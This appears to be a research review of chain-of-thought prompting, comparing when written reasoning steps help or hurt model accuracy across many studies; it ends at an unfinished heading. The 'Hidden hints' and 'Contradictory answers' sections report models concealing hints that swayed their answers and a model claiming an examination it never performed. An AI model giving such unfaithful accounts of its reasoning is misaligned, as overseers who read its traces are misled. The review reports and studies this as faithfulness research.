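Cutting off the end of a chain also removes the sentence that states the answer, which makes the first test harder to interpret. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) corrupted the final third of GSM8K solutions and had a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answer from them. Accuracy fell by 76 percentage points. When Garcia first deleted the answer line and kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. Garcia also gave models correct reasoning that ended in a wrong answer line. Several models of about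 7 billion parameters got almost every such problem wrong, while a 14-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line 30% of the time and a 32-billion-parameter model 1% of the time. The small models were largely copying the last answer they had read. Adding a mistake partway through is probably a better test, because the model then has to write the rest of the solution itself.

### Wrong steps in the middle

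Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave 13 models the beginning of a GSM8K solution and had them finish it. They compared correct beginnings with five kinds of altered ones, using 100 problems for each kind. The most damaging alteration was an arithmetic error, such as 9 × 4 = 15, which lowered average accuracy from 96.4% to 78.4%.

| Model | Parameters | Correct beginning | Arithmetic error |
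|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 3 billion | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 billion | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 96% | 61% |
| Ministral 8B | 8 billion | 98% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 billion | 99% | 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 billion | 99% | 96% |
| Mistral Large | 675 billion | 97% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 685 billion | 98% | 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | not published | 98% | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not published | 99% | 95% |
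| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not published | 98% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | not published | 97% | 98% |
| GPT-5.2 | not published | 99% | 92% |

The other alterations did less harm. Switching units partway through, for example from minutes to seconds, lowered scores by 8.6 points on average, although some questions did not specify a unit for the answer. Adding a false equation attributed to the problem's author lowered scores by about 3 points, leaving out steps by about 2, and adding irrelevant remarks by less than half a point. With only 100 problems per alteration, the small differences among the large models mean little.

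The models handled the errors differently in their completions. In one problem, Mark has 14 buttons, receives 42 more and gives away half. The altered solution gave the total as 54 instead of 56, and GPT-4o mini halved 54 without comment. In another, the altered solution gave 40 minus 7 as 89. Gemini 3 Flash called this a typo and used 33. Mistral Large also arrived at 33, after writing that it would review the solution, but did not identify which figure was wrong.

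Gemini 3 Flash recovered from a wrong step by writing new ones, so its answer may still have depended on written steps. The experiment therefore measures how much a model relies on a particular step, not whether it needs written steps at all. The solutions also came from the benchmark, and a model may respond differently to supplied text than to its own.

### Harder problems

The small effects on easy questions invite the reply that a model can dispense with its steps only when it doesn't need them. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on the models' own chains of thought. They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. For Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model, the results were:

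| Benchmark | Accuracy before any change | Wrong answers after the altered step |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 57.9% | 40.9% |

These figures alone cannot separate the effect of difficulty from that of the alteration, because the researchers altered the benchmarks in different ways. On GSM8K they changed numbers and operators, while on the other two they inserted misleading text, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. They therefore tested the missing combinations and found that difficulty mattered far more than the kind of alteration. Misleading text on GSM8K led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases, while changed numbers in the multi-step arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard did so in 64.5%.

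Jia and Mu found a similar pattern with Llama 3.1 8B. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output carried fewer errors through to the answer, and the rate varied less between tasks. All three models are small, and difficulty is measured by the model's own accuracy, so a hard task may just be one that the model is bad at. Within MMLU, the share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. Questions about facts seldom need long reasoning, so part of the effect may be that a model unsure of a fact accepts a confident false statement about it.

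The 3.9% for Gemma 2 on GSM8K also looks surprisingly low compared with the 56 points that the smaller Gemma 3 lost on the same benchmark in the previous experiment. The two experiments used different models and took the steps from different sources, but neither study shows which difference explains the gap.

### Worked examples with invalid reasoning

A wrong step in a worked example harms a model's answers less than one might expect. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the examples in a few-shot prompt so that the reasoning made no sense but the final answers were still correct. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid solution adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid solution calculates that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds the 35 they ate to get 45,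 then subtracts 6, a number that isn't in the problem, to get 39.

With text-davinci-002, the GPT-3 version in Kojima and colleagues' experiments, the results on 800 GSM8K problems were:

| Worked examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Bare answers | 15.4% |
| Valid steps | 48.5% |
| Invalid steps | 39.5% |
| Valid steps in scrambled order | 23.1% |
| Steps about a different problem | 11.0% |

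When the examples contained invalid reasoning, the model still reached 81% of the score it got with valid examples, and kept 73% of the gain over examples that showed only answers. When it solved a problem correctly after reading invalid examples, its own reasoning was almost always valid. It had learned from the examples to write steps that use the numbers in the question and build on each other, and it already knew the arithmetic from training. When the steps in the examples belonged to a different problem, the model did worse than with examples that showed only answers.

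The finding is about the text in the prompt, so it is consistent with the evidence that errors in a model's own steps can spoil its answer. But if a worked example raises accuracy, the method it demonstrates may not be the reason. GSM8K also made this result more likely, because text-davinci-002 could already add and subtract. An example that teaches an unfamiliar procedure might need to be correct.

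### Hidden hints

To test whether a model's written steps include what influenced its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option. If the model switches to that option, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought mentions it.

In 2023, before reasoning models were available, Turpin and colleagues tested planted influences of this kind, including answers suggested by a supposed expert and worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), these influences affected the models' answers but did not appear in their explanations. In April 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hints. Young reports disclosure rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet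 and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

Reasoning models nevertheless disclose a cue's influence more often than ordinary models do. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) compares the two types on seven kinds of cues. DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate ranged from 0% to 59.4% depending on the cue, while the rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training, never exceeded 6.7%.

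Young repeated the Anthropic design with 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public, and collected 10,276 switched answers. Disclosure averaged 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It had no clear relation to model size but depended heavily on the kind of hint. Models disclosed 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorized access to the answer key, 53.9% of those attributed to a Stanford professor, and 35.5% of those in which the model was told it had chosen the option before.

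These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young's test used more explicit hints and a judge that accepted a broader range of mentions, and the model may have changed between the two tests. A second way of classifying the same answers raised the overall average from 69.7% to 82.6%. Some models may also have switched to the hinted option by chance, in which case there was nothing to disclose.

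Reasoning models usually write a chain of thought first and then a separate response. Someone who reads only the response may miss even influences that appear in the chain. In a rough keyword search, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains but only 28.6% of the responses. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, a mention of the hint appeared in 93% of the chains and none of the responses.

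*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that hints inserted directly into the reasoning changed the models' answers. Qwen models followed the hints almost every time, while DeepSeek-R1 partly resisted the plausible ones. When the hint was plausible, DeepSeek-R1 disclosed it 35.3% of the time and Qwen3-8B 14.2%.

### Contradictory answers

Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar behavior without them. The researchers asked models 4,834 pairs of questions. In each pair, exactly one answer should be yes, as with "Is place X south of place Y?" and "Is place Y south of place X?" Each model answered every question ten times, step by step.

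Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked about the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. Asked whether the river was further south, it compared their latitudes and correctly answered no in 99% of its attempts. Asked whether the salt flat was further south, it wrongly answered no in 63%, often on the grounds that the comparison makes no sense for places on different continents. Each argument looks reasonable on its own, but the two are inconsistent.

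The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general lean toward yes or no on that type of question. The rates for a selection of models were:

| Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
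| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ordinary mode | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 tokens of reasoning | 0.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

The order of the names may instead affect which facts a model recalls, and the model may then reach its answer by reasoning from those facts. This could account for many of the cases, because in about half of the unfaithful pairs the model cited inconsistent facts but didn't switch its argument. In another 18%, it used the same facts but argued differently. Arcuschin and colleagues could also partly predict Llama 3.3's lean toward yes or no from its internal values before it began to reason. This suggests that the lean comes before the reasoning, but doesn't prove that the lean causes the answer.

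They found another kind of gap between steps and answers in problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in ordinary mode, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one combination for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that a careful examination of the constraints had ruled out every n from 2 upward. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the chain doesn't include that examination.

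### Checklists in prompts

A prompt may tell a model to list its assumptions, check the units and test the result before it answers. The model can write a line for each item and still reach its answer some other way, just as Claude reported an examination that it had not written out. This is an inference from related cases, since none of these experiments used a checklist. It means a trace that covers every item is only weak evidence that the instruction worked. Stronger evidence would be higher accuracy with the checklist than without it, or a finding that changing the result of one item changes what follows.

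OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that 13 reasoning models were generally poor at following instructions about the form of their reasoning.

A checklist is least likely to affect the answer when the model could answer correctly without it. If a problem takes more serial computation than the model can do in one pass, the model has to write intermediate results and use them. Telling the model to convert all lengths to inches and write them down produces values that the later arithmetic needs, whereas a model told to confirm that the units are correct can say so without checking.

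## On which tasks do written steps help, and on which do they hurt?

Written steps help most with mathematics and formal logic. They usually raise accuracy by a few percentage points at most on questions of fact, common sense and reading comprehension. On some tasks they lower accuracy, which tends to happen when the model has to pick up a pattern that is hard to describe or when the chain of thought becomes very long.

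### Gains by type of task

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) began *To CoT or not to CoT?* by reviewing published results. They took all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and kept the 516 that mentioned chain of thought at least twice. Of these, 110 compared chain-of-thought prompting with direct answering on the same model and the same questions, giving 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Where a paper had tried several prompts of either type, Sprague's team used the best one. They excluded methods that call a model several times or give it tools.

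Written steps raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks such as tracking a coin through several flips, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. Across these three categories, accuracy averaged 45.5% without steps and 56.9% with them. In the other categories combined, it averaged 56.1% without steps and 56.8% with them. Several of the larger gains outside mathematics and logic came from tasks that still involve calculation, such as a BIG-Bench Hard task about following directions that requires the model to count paces.

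Sprague and colleagues then ran their own tests on 20 datasets with 14 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. They used a generic reasoning prompt without worked examples. The averages over all models were:

| Type of task | Direct answering | With written steps | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | +27.6 |
| Symbolic tasks and formal logic | 45.2% | 56.1% | +10.9 |
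| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | +4.2 |
| Soft reasoning (such as short murder mysteries) | 58.3% | 60.3% | +2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | +0.9 |

These averages combine very different results. With written steps, Qwen 2 7B rose from 20.7% to 87.9% on GSM8K. On GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions that also counts as mathematics here, all 14 models scored between 18% and 29% with either prompt, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. GPT-4o rose from 70.8% to 87.6% on the murder mysteries with steps, while Qwen 2 72B fell from 69.0% to 56.3% on questions that require combining several facts.

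On knowledge, soft reasoning and common sense tasks, written steps produced statistically significant gains in only 59 of the 182 combinations of model and dataset. Of those 59, 26 were on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU Pro.

Four common wordings of the generic prompt gave similar results with Llama 3.1 8B on seven datasets. Adding worked examples rarely changed which tasks benefited from written steps. An exception was a set of puzzles about assigning people to jobs. With the generic prompt, writing out steps lowered Gemini 1.5 Flash's score on these puzzles from 55.2% to 48.8%. With one worked example in the prompt, its score was 54.4% when the example gave only the answer and 90.0% when it also showed the steps. Sprague and colleagues suggest that the final step of these puzzles is hard to describe in an instruction and easier to show in an example.

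### The equals sign

MMLU covers so many subjects that an average gain doesn't show which questions benefit from written steps. Sprague and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which ones do from the words in the question and in the model's response. An equals sign in either text predicted the gain at least as well as the classifier did. One appeared for about 10% of MMLU questions and 42% of MMLU Pro questions, with small differences between models.

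| Model | Gain on MMLU, in points | Share from questions with "=" | Gain on MMLU Pro, in points | Share from questions with "=" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.0 | 10% | 1.6 | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.9 | 94% | 11.4 | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 4.2 | 58% | 17.7 | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2 | 72% | 16.2 | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.9 | 52% | 10.0 | 86% |

An equals sign indicates calculation in any subject. Business was among the MMLU Pro subjects that gained most from written steps, because many of its questions require calculating amounts of money.

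Sprague and colleagues conclude that direct answering is almost as accurate as writing out steps on questions without an equals sign. The MMLU Pro figures support this well, but the MMLU figures are less clear. About 62% of the median model's small gain on MMLU came from questions with the sign, so a good part came from questions without it. The sign is also of limited use for deciding in advance whether to ask for steps, because it may appear only in the response.

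### Planning and calculation

A model that solves a word problem has to work out what to calculate and then calculate it. To separate the two, Sprague and colleagues had models write a formal plan, which was a Python program for arithmetic and a set of logical formulas for logic. The model then either answered at once from its plan or worked through the plan in writing. In a third version, a separate program carried out the plan: a Python interpreter for arithmetic and an automated theorem prover for logic. The results for Llama 3.1 70B, with worked examples in every prompt, were:

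| Method | GSM8K | GSM8K with larger numbers | ContextHub (simple deductions) | FOLIO (logic in everyday language) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 39.1% | 12.8% | 50.0% | 69.5% |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 42.2% | 15.8% | 53.5% | 72.9% |
| Plan, then written steps | 94.7% | 49.7% | 65.5% | 73.9% |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 96.1% | 47.8% | 67.5% | 72.4% |
| Plan, then separate program | 94.4% | 68.0% | 91.7% | 70.0% |

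The plan by itself added only three or four points. Most of the gain in arithmetic came from writing out the calculation, and a program calculated better still when the numbers were large. (Llama 3.1 8B gained 33 points from a plan alone on ContextHub, but its direct answers had been worse than guessing.)

On ordinary GSM8K problems, the separate program did slightly worse than chain of thought for three of the four models in this test, presumably because the models could already handle small numbers. The program is also useful only if the model can translate the problem into its language. On FOLIO, it could not run 17% of the formulas that Llama 3.1 70B wrote, and the researchers replaced the missing answers with random guesses.

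In this experiment, the model wrote a new plan for each question, whereas a domain-specific planning instruction is written by a person and covers a whole kind of task. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much such an instruction adds, but it suggests that one that names the steps would probably add little if it left the model no room to carry them out.

### Results from reasoning models

All 14 models date from before 2025, and none was a reasoning model. Models have since become much better at long calculations, so the sizes of these gains are out of date. Later work still finds that the benefit depends on the task. According to *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, extended thinking helped with questions about what a speaker means, where the model could reconsider a literal reading. It hurt on some questions about everyday physics and on trick questions about the scope of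 a word, where the model sometimes started with the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports something similar for questions about what other people know or believe. Long reasoning was associated with wrong answers, and models did best with a moderate amount. They often started from the answer options and looked for a justification for one of them. Instructing them to reason first and then match the result to an option reduced this problem.

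### Tasks where thinking also harms people

Psychologists know several tasks that people do worse when they deliberate. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, used six of them to look for tasks on which chain-of-thought prompting lowers a model's accuracy. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* reports losses on three kinds:

- **Implicit statistical learning.** People can pick up regularities without being able to state them. In a typical experiment, they study strings of letters that follow hidden rules, then judge whether new strings fit.
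- **Visual recognition.** Describing a face in words can make it harder to recognize afterwards, since the description leaves out most of what distinguishes it from similar faces.
- **Categories with exceptions.** A learner who looks for a general rule may keep applying it to the cases that break it.

Pan and colleagues describe the losses as substantial. In each case, the useful information is hard to put into a short verbal rule, so a model that writes down such a rule and follows it may leave out information the task requires. Comparing models with people is a good way to find such tasks, but it doesn't establish that models fail for the same reason, since people have limits of memory and attention that models don't share.

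### Inferring a pattern from examples

Written steps also hurt when the model has to infer a rule from pairs of inputs and outputs and apply it to a new input. For example, if [4, 7, 1] becomes [1, 7, 4] and [2, 9] becomes [9, 2], the rule is to reverse the list. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on nine datasets of this type, with 8,594 problems in all, including number lists, grid puzzles and translation into artificial languages. The example pairs never contained reasoning, and the prompts differed only in whether they told the model to reason or to answer directly.

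Direct answering was on average 5.1 percentage points more accurate than answering with written steps, or 20% in relative terms. It was 8.0 points ahead of ReAct and 9.6 ahead of Tree of Thoughts, two more elaborate reasoning prompts. Larger models such as GPT-4o sometimes did equally well with written steps, but seldom better. On the two datasets where the researchers varied the number of example pairs from 3 to 15, the disadvantage of written steps grew with the number of pairs.

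One reason written steps can hurt is that they separate the examples from the answer. Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering, and accuracy generally fell as this text got longer. Accuracy rose again when they moved a model's own reasoning ahead of the examples. But distance can't be the whole explanation, because on two datasets meaningless text did less harm than the reasoning, even when the meaningless text was longer.

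The written reasoning was often wrong. Models were better at applying a rule the researchers gave them than at finding it themselves. On MiniSCAN, an artificial-language task, they found the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3% of cases, yet 16.7% of their answers after written steps were right. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models still recognized the pattern without stating it, as they do when they answer directly, and that the wrong explanation interfered. These results suggest that stating a known rule in the prompt could remove much of the difficulty, but the task would then no longer require models to find the rule.

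Reasoning models narrowed the gap but did not clearly close it. On three of the datasets, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8%, compared with 26.5% for DeepSeek V3 and 28.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, both answering directly. The reasoning models o1-mini and QwQ-32B scored 18.7% and 13.5%. The reasoning models wrote about 40 times as many tokens. All of these models are from 2024 or early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do with such puzzles.

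### Broad tasks and deep tasks

In one setting, the Harvard study *Boule or Baguette?* (Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan, 2026) found that written steps helped less on problems that needed more of them, the opposite of what the theory of serial computation suggests. The researchers generated more than 23 million statements of propositional logic, which combine simple claims with words such as "and", "or" and "implies", and had a model decide whether each statement was true.

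The researchers fine-tuned pairs of models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families. One model in each pair learned to write a proof and then the verdict, and the other learned to give only the verdict. The researchers trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

They compared collections of statements by depth, the number of steps a proof takes, and by breadth, the number of different statements of a given size. The broadest collection allowed every kind of statement. The deepest contained versions of the pigeonhole principle, which is that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least one hole holds two or more pigeons. These statements all look much alike, but their proofs can be extremely long.

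Models that wrote proofs usually did better than models that answered directly on broad, shallow collections of statements, but they did worse on narrow, deep ones, by as much as 50 percentage points on the pigeonhole statements. They generally gave fewer wrong verdicts. An important reason they failed on deep statements was that they never finished the proof and so gave no verdict.

Tong and colleagues found the same reversal in a much simpler task that they could analyze mathematically. A one-layer transformer had to tell whether one symbol comes before another in one of several separate sequences. Adding sequences made the task broader, and lengthening them made it deeper. As the number of sequences grew, the model that answered directly became worse at judging symbols farther apart than those in its training, while the model that first listed the whole sequence did not. Greater depth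 favored the direct model. To handle sequences twice as long, it had to represent each symbol with about twice as many numbers, while the model with written steps needed about four times as many. This is because the model with written steps had more trouble picking out the relevant symbol as its list grew longer.

*Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a Kempner Institute summary by two of the researchers, draws the general conclusion that written steps help when a task contains many varied problems that each take a few steps, and hurt when the problems are alike and each takes many steps. This doesn't contradict the theory of serial computation, because the theory concerns what a transformer with suitable parameters could do, while the experiment measured what models learned. The experiment was also narrow, since the models imitated fixed proofs, including the dead ends of an automatic search, and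 chose between only two verdicts. A reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning develops its own way of working and might find a shorter argument.

### How errors compound

Longer chains also give the model more chances to make a mistake. If every step must be right and each is right with probability p, independently of the others, then a chain of T steps is right with probability p^T. When p is 98%, a ten-step chain has about an 82% chance of being right, and a thirty-step chain has about a 55% chance.

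| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 1% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

Small improvements in the accuracy of each step therefore matter a great deal in long chains. The table also shows when steps are worth writing. If a model answers a question directly with 60% accuracy, a chain of 25 steps at 98% each does better, with 60.3% accuracy, but a chain of 26 does worse, with 59.1%. In practice, direct accuracy also tends to fall as problems get longer, so the break-even point moves.

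Real steps aren't independent. Misreading the question may make every later step wrong. A model can also correct an earlier mistake, which the formula doesn't account for. The larger models often did this when researchers planted arithmetic errors in their solutions.

Several studies have found that accuracy first rises and then falls as chains get longer, and *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) calls this pattern common among reasoning models. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes work by Wu and colleagues, who attribute the fall to accumulating errors and find that the best length shrinks as models become more capable. Stronger models presumably need fewer steps because they can take larger ones without making mistakes. *The Deterministic Horizon* instead attributes the errors to the limited capacity of attention. Some of the decline may also come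 from problem difficulty, because models write more when a problem is hard for them.

### Taking a majority vote

One remedy for unreliable chains is self-consistency, introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The model writes several chains, and the most common final answer is returned regardless of the reasoning behind it. In earlier chain-of-thought experiments, the model picked the most probable token at each point, which produces the same chain every time. For self-consistency, it instead draws each token at random according to its probabilities, so repeated attempts produce different chains.

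Suppose a model attempts the following problem five times. Adam buys 13 tickets at $9 each, goes on one ride and has 4 tickets left. How much did the ride cost?

| Attempt | What the model does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds that Adam used 9 tickets, and multiplies by $9 | $81 |
| 2 | Finds the cost of the ride, then subtracts it from the total | $36 |
| 3 | Subtracts the value of 4 tickets from the total | $81 |
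| 4 | Gives the price of all 13 tickets | $117 |
| 5 | Finds that Adam used 9 tickets, and multiplies by $9 | $81 |

Three of the five attempts reach $81, so it wins the vote even though the other two failed. The method relies on correct chains agreeing with each other more often than wrong chains, which can err in many different ways.

Wang and colleagues used the worked examples from the original chain-of-thought study and took a vote over 40 attempts. Voting added 17.9 percentage points to the largest PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K, 12.5 on AQuA and 1.7 on commonsense multiple choice. Weaker models gained less in some cases, and LaMDA scored 8.2% on the four-word letter task with or without voting. Weighting the votes by the probability the model assigned to each chain made almost no difference, because right and wrong chains had similar probabilities.

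Voting fails when one particular wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 40% of a model's attempts are right, a large vote will almost certainly be right when the other attempts are spread over many answers, but almost certainly wrong when 45% of the attempts share the same mistake. In the second case, more attempts make the wrong result more likely. With two possible answers, the right one needs more than half of the votes. The majority of three attempts is right 78% of the time if each attempt is right 70% of the time, but only 35% of the time if each is right 40% of the time.

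Voting removes random slips, but not a misunderstanding that most attempts share. Most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers about the Argentine salt flat were wrong in the same way, so a vote would have confirmed the error. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, so it is harder to apply to an essay or a business plan.

### When to expect a gain

Written steps are likely to help when a task's answer depends on several results that build on one another. One example is calculating an invoice total with a discount, a tax and a shipping charge, because the tax depends on the discounted price. Written steps are less likely to help with recalling a country's capital, which involves no intermediate results.

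Each step should also be easier for the model than the whole problem. Written steps can't help a model that lacks the knowledge for any of them, and they add little if the model can already solve the whole problem at once. The tasks that meet this condition therefore change as models improve. Without written steps, Llama 2 7B solved 6.9% of GSM8K problems and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 62.2%. Written steps raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 34 points out of a possible 38.

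For written steps to help, it must also be possible to put the intermediate results into words accurately. This is possible for a subtotal or the position of a piece on a board, but mostly not for the look of a face or the feel of a familiar pattern. These conditions are inferred from experiments on different models and tasks, and they don't give a threshold. They suggest whether it's worth comparing written steps with direct answering on a new task. If the steps are pure calculation that a program can do, the comparison should also include using a program.

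## What does a domain-specific planning instruction add to "think step by step"?

A domain-specific planning instruction can give the model an order of steps, which makes it less likely to skip one, and facts about the field that the question leaves out. It usually also gets the model to write out its steps, but so does "Let's think step by step." To show that the domain content helps, the instruction therefore has to outperform a generic prompt, not just direct answering. In experiments that compare the two prompts, results range from large gains to clear losses, depending on the task.

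### What a prompt can supply

Suppose a user asks for the price of a two-year bond with a face value of 1,000, a 5% coupon and a 4% yield. The issuer pays 5% of the face value each year (the coupon) and repays the 1,000 at the end. The yield is the annual return that buyers require, and the price is what the future payments are worth today at that rate. A prompt for this question can supply five kinds of help:

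| What the prompt supplies | Text for the bond question |
|---|---|
| A signal to write steps | "Let's think step by step." |
| A general plan | "First make a plan, then carry it out." |
| A procedure for the field | "List each payment and its date. Discount each one at the yield for the time until that date. Add the results." |
| Facts and rules of the field | "This bond pays half its coupon every six months. Use half the annual yield for each half-year." |
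| Worked examples | A solved problem about another bond |

Given only "think step by step," the model has to supply the method for pricing a bond. If it supplies the right one, it divides the first payment of 50 by 1.04 and the second payment of 1,050 by 1.04² to get 48.08 and 970.78, which add up to 1,018.86. A general plan gives the model a chance to detect a missing payment before it starts calculating, but the model still has to supply the plan's content.

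The procedure guards against particular mistakes. For example, a model might add up the payments and discount the total of 1,100 over two years. The result, 1,017.01, is too low because the first coupon arrives after one year. An instruction to discount each payment over the time until it arrives rules out this mistake.

The facts in the tailored prompt change the correct answer. If the bond pays 25 every six months, the model discounts four payments at 2% per half-year, and the price is 1,019.04. The question doesn't specify how often the bond pays, and conventions differ: US Treasury notes pay every six months, German government bonds once a year. The model therefore can't determine by reasoning alone which price the user wants. The tailored prompt helps here by supplying the convention, not by improving the reasoning.

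A worked example can convey both the procedure and the convention without stating either. A model shown a one-year bond with payments of 30 and 1,030, discounted at 2.5% per half-year to 1,009.64, can copy both the method and the half-yearly schedule. Kojima's comparison of the generic phrase with solved problems therefore could not show which part of the examples helped.

Suppose a researcher tests two prompts on such questions, and the answer key gives 1,019.04 for one of them. The generic prompt produces 1,018.86, which is marked wrong, and the tailored prompt produces 1,019.04. But the tailored prompt's sentence about half-yearly payments would have corrected the generic prompt's answer too. To measure what the procedure adds, the researcher has to give both prompts the same facts.

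### Unstated requirements

Models can often fill in what a prompt leaves out, but not reliably. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) collected 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4o and o3-mini with prompts that stated only half of a task's requirements. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. On average, though, accuracy on a requirement was 22.6% lower when the prompt left it out.

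The models guessed 70.7% of requirements about format but only 22.9% of conditional ones, such as mentioning visas when a trip crosses a border. A coupon schedule resembles the conditional requirements because it depends on the country and the type of bond.

Stating every requirement is not a good remedy. When Yang and colleagues increased the number of requirements in a prompt from 1 to 19, accuracy on those requirements fell by up to 19%. Many of the requirements developers write are also unnecessary, since the models already met 65.2% of the requirements from existing prompts without being told. None of the three tasks involves long calculations, so the figures may differ for a problem like the bond.

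The usefulness of domain content doesn't seem to come from specialist vocabulary. *Prompt Engineering* (2025), a thesis on questions from science, law and medicine, reports that making nouns more specific had little effect beyond a certain point, and that making verbs more specific significantly worsened results on reasoning tasks.

### Least-to-most prompting

Some methods fall between the generic phrase and a procedure that a person writes for one field. In these, the model works out part of the procedure itself. Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use two stages:

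1. The model reads examples of problems split into smaller ones, then splits the new problem in the same way.
2. The model solves the smaller problems in order. Each prompt includes the answers so far, and the original question comes last.

To join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", the model first solves "think, machine" to get "ke", then adds the "g" of "learning" to get "keg". With the ordinary chain-of-thought prompt used for comparison, the model collects all three letters from scratch. Both prompts contain the same two solved examples, a two-word list and a three-word list.

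The results for code-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained on program code, were:

| Task | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters, 4 words | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| SCAN (turning commands into actions), long commands | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| DROP (reading questions with numbers), football | 59.6% | 73.4% |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |
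| GSM8K, two steps | 76.7% | 74.5% |
| GSM8K, five or more steps | 39.1% | 45.2% |

Least-to-most prompting helped most when every problem could be split in the same obvious way. For instance, a list of twelve words is a list of eleven with one more at the end. Giving the ordinary prompt eight examples instead of two raised its score on twelve words only to 38.4%, so extra text can't explain least-to-most prompting's higher score. On SCAN, the least-to-most prompt included eight examples of splitting commands that the ordinary prompt lacked, so the comparison is less even.

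The gain was small on GSM8K, whose problems can be split in many different ways. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem it had failed if a person split the problem correctly by hand, so choosing the steps was evidently an obstacle. But they point out that someone who has split a problem correctly has already mostly solved it. Their examples also work for only one kind of problem. Examples of splitting math word problems don't show a model how to approach a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

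### Plan-and-Solve

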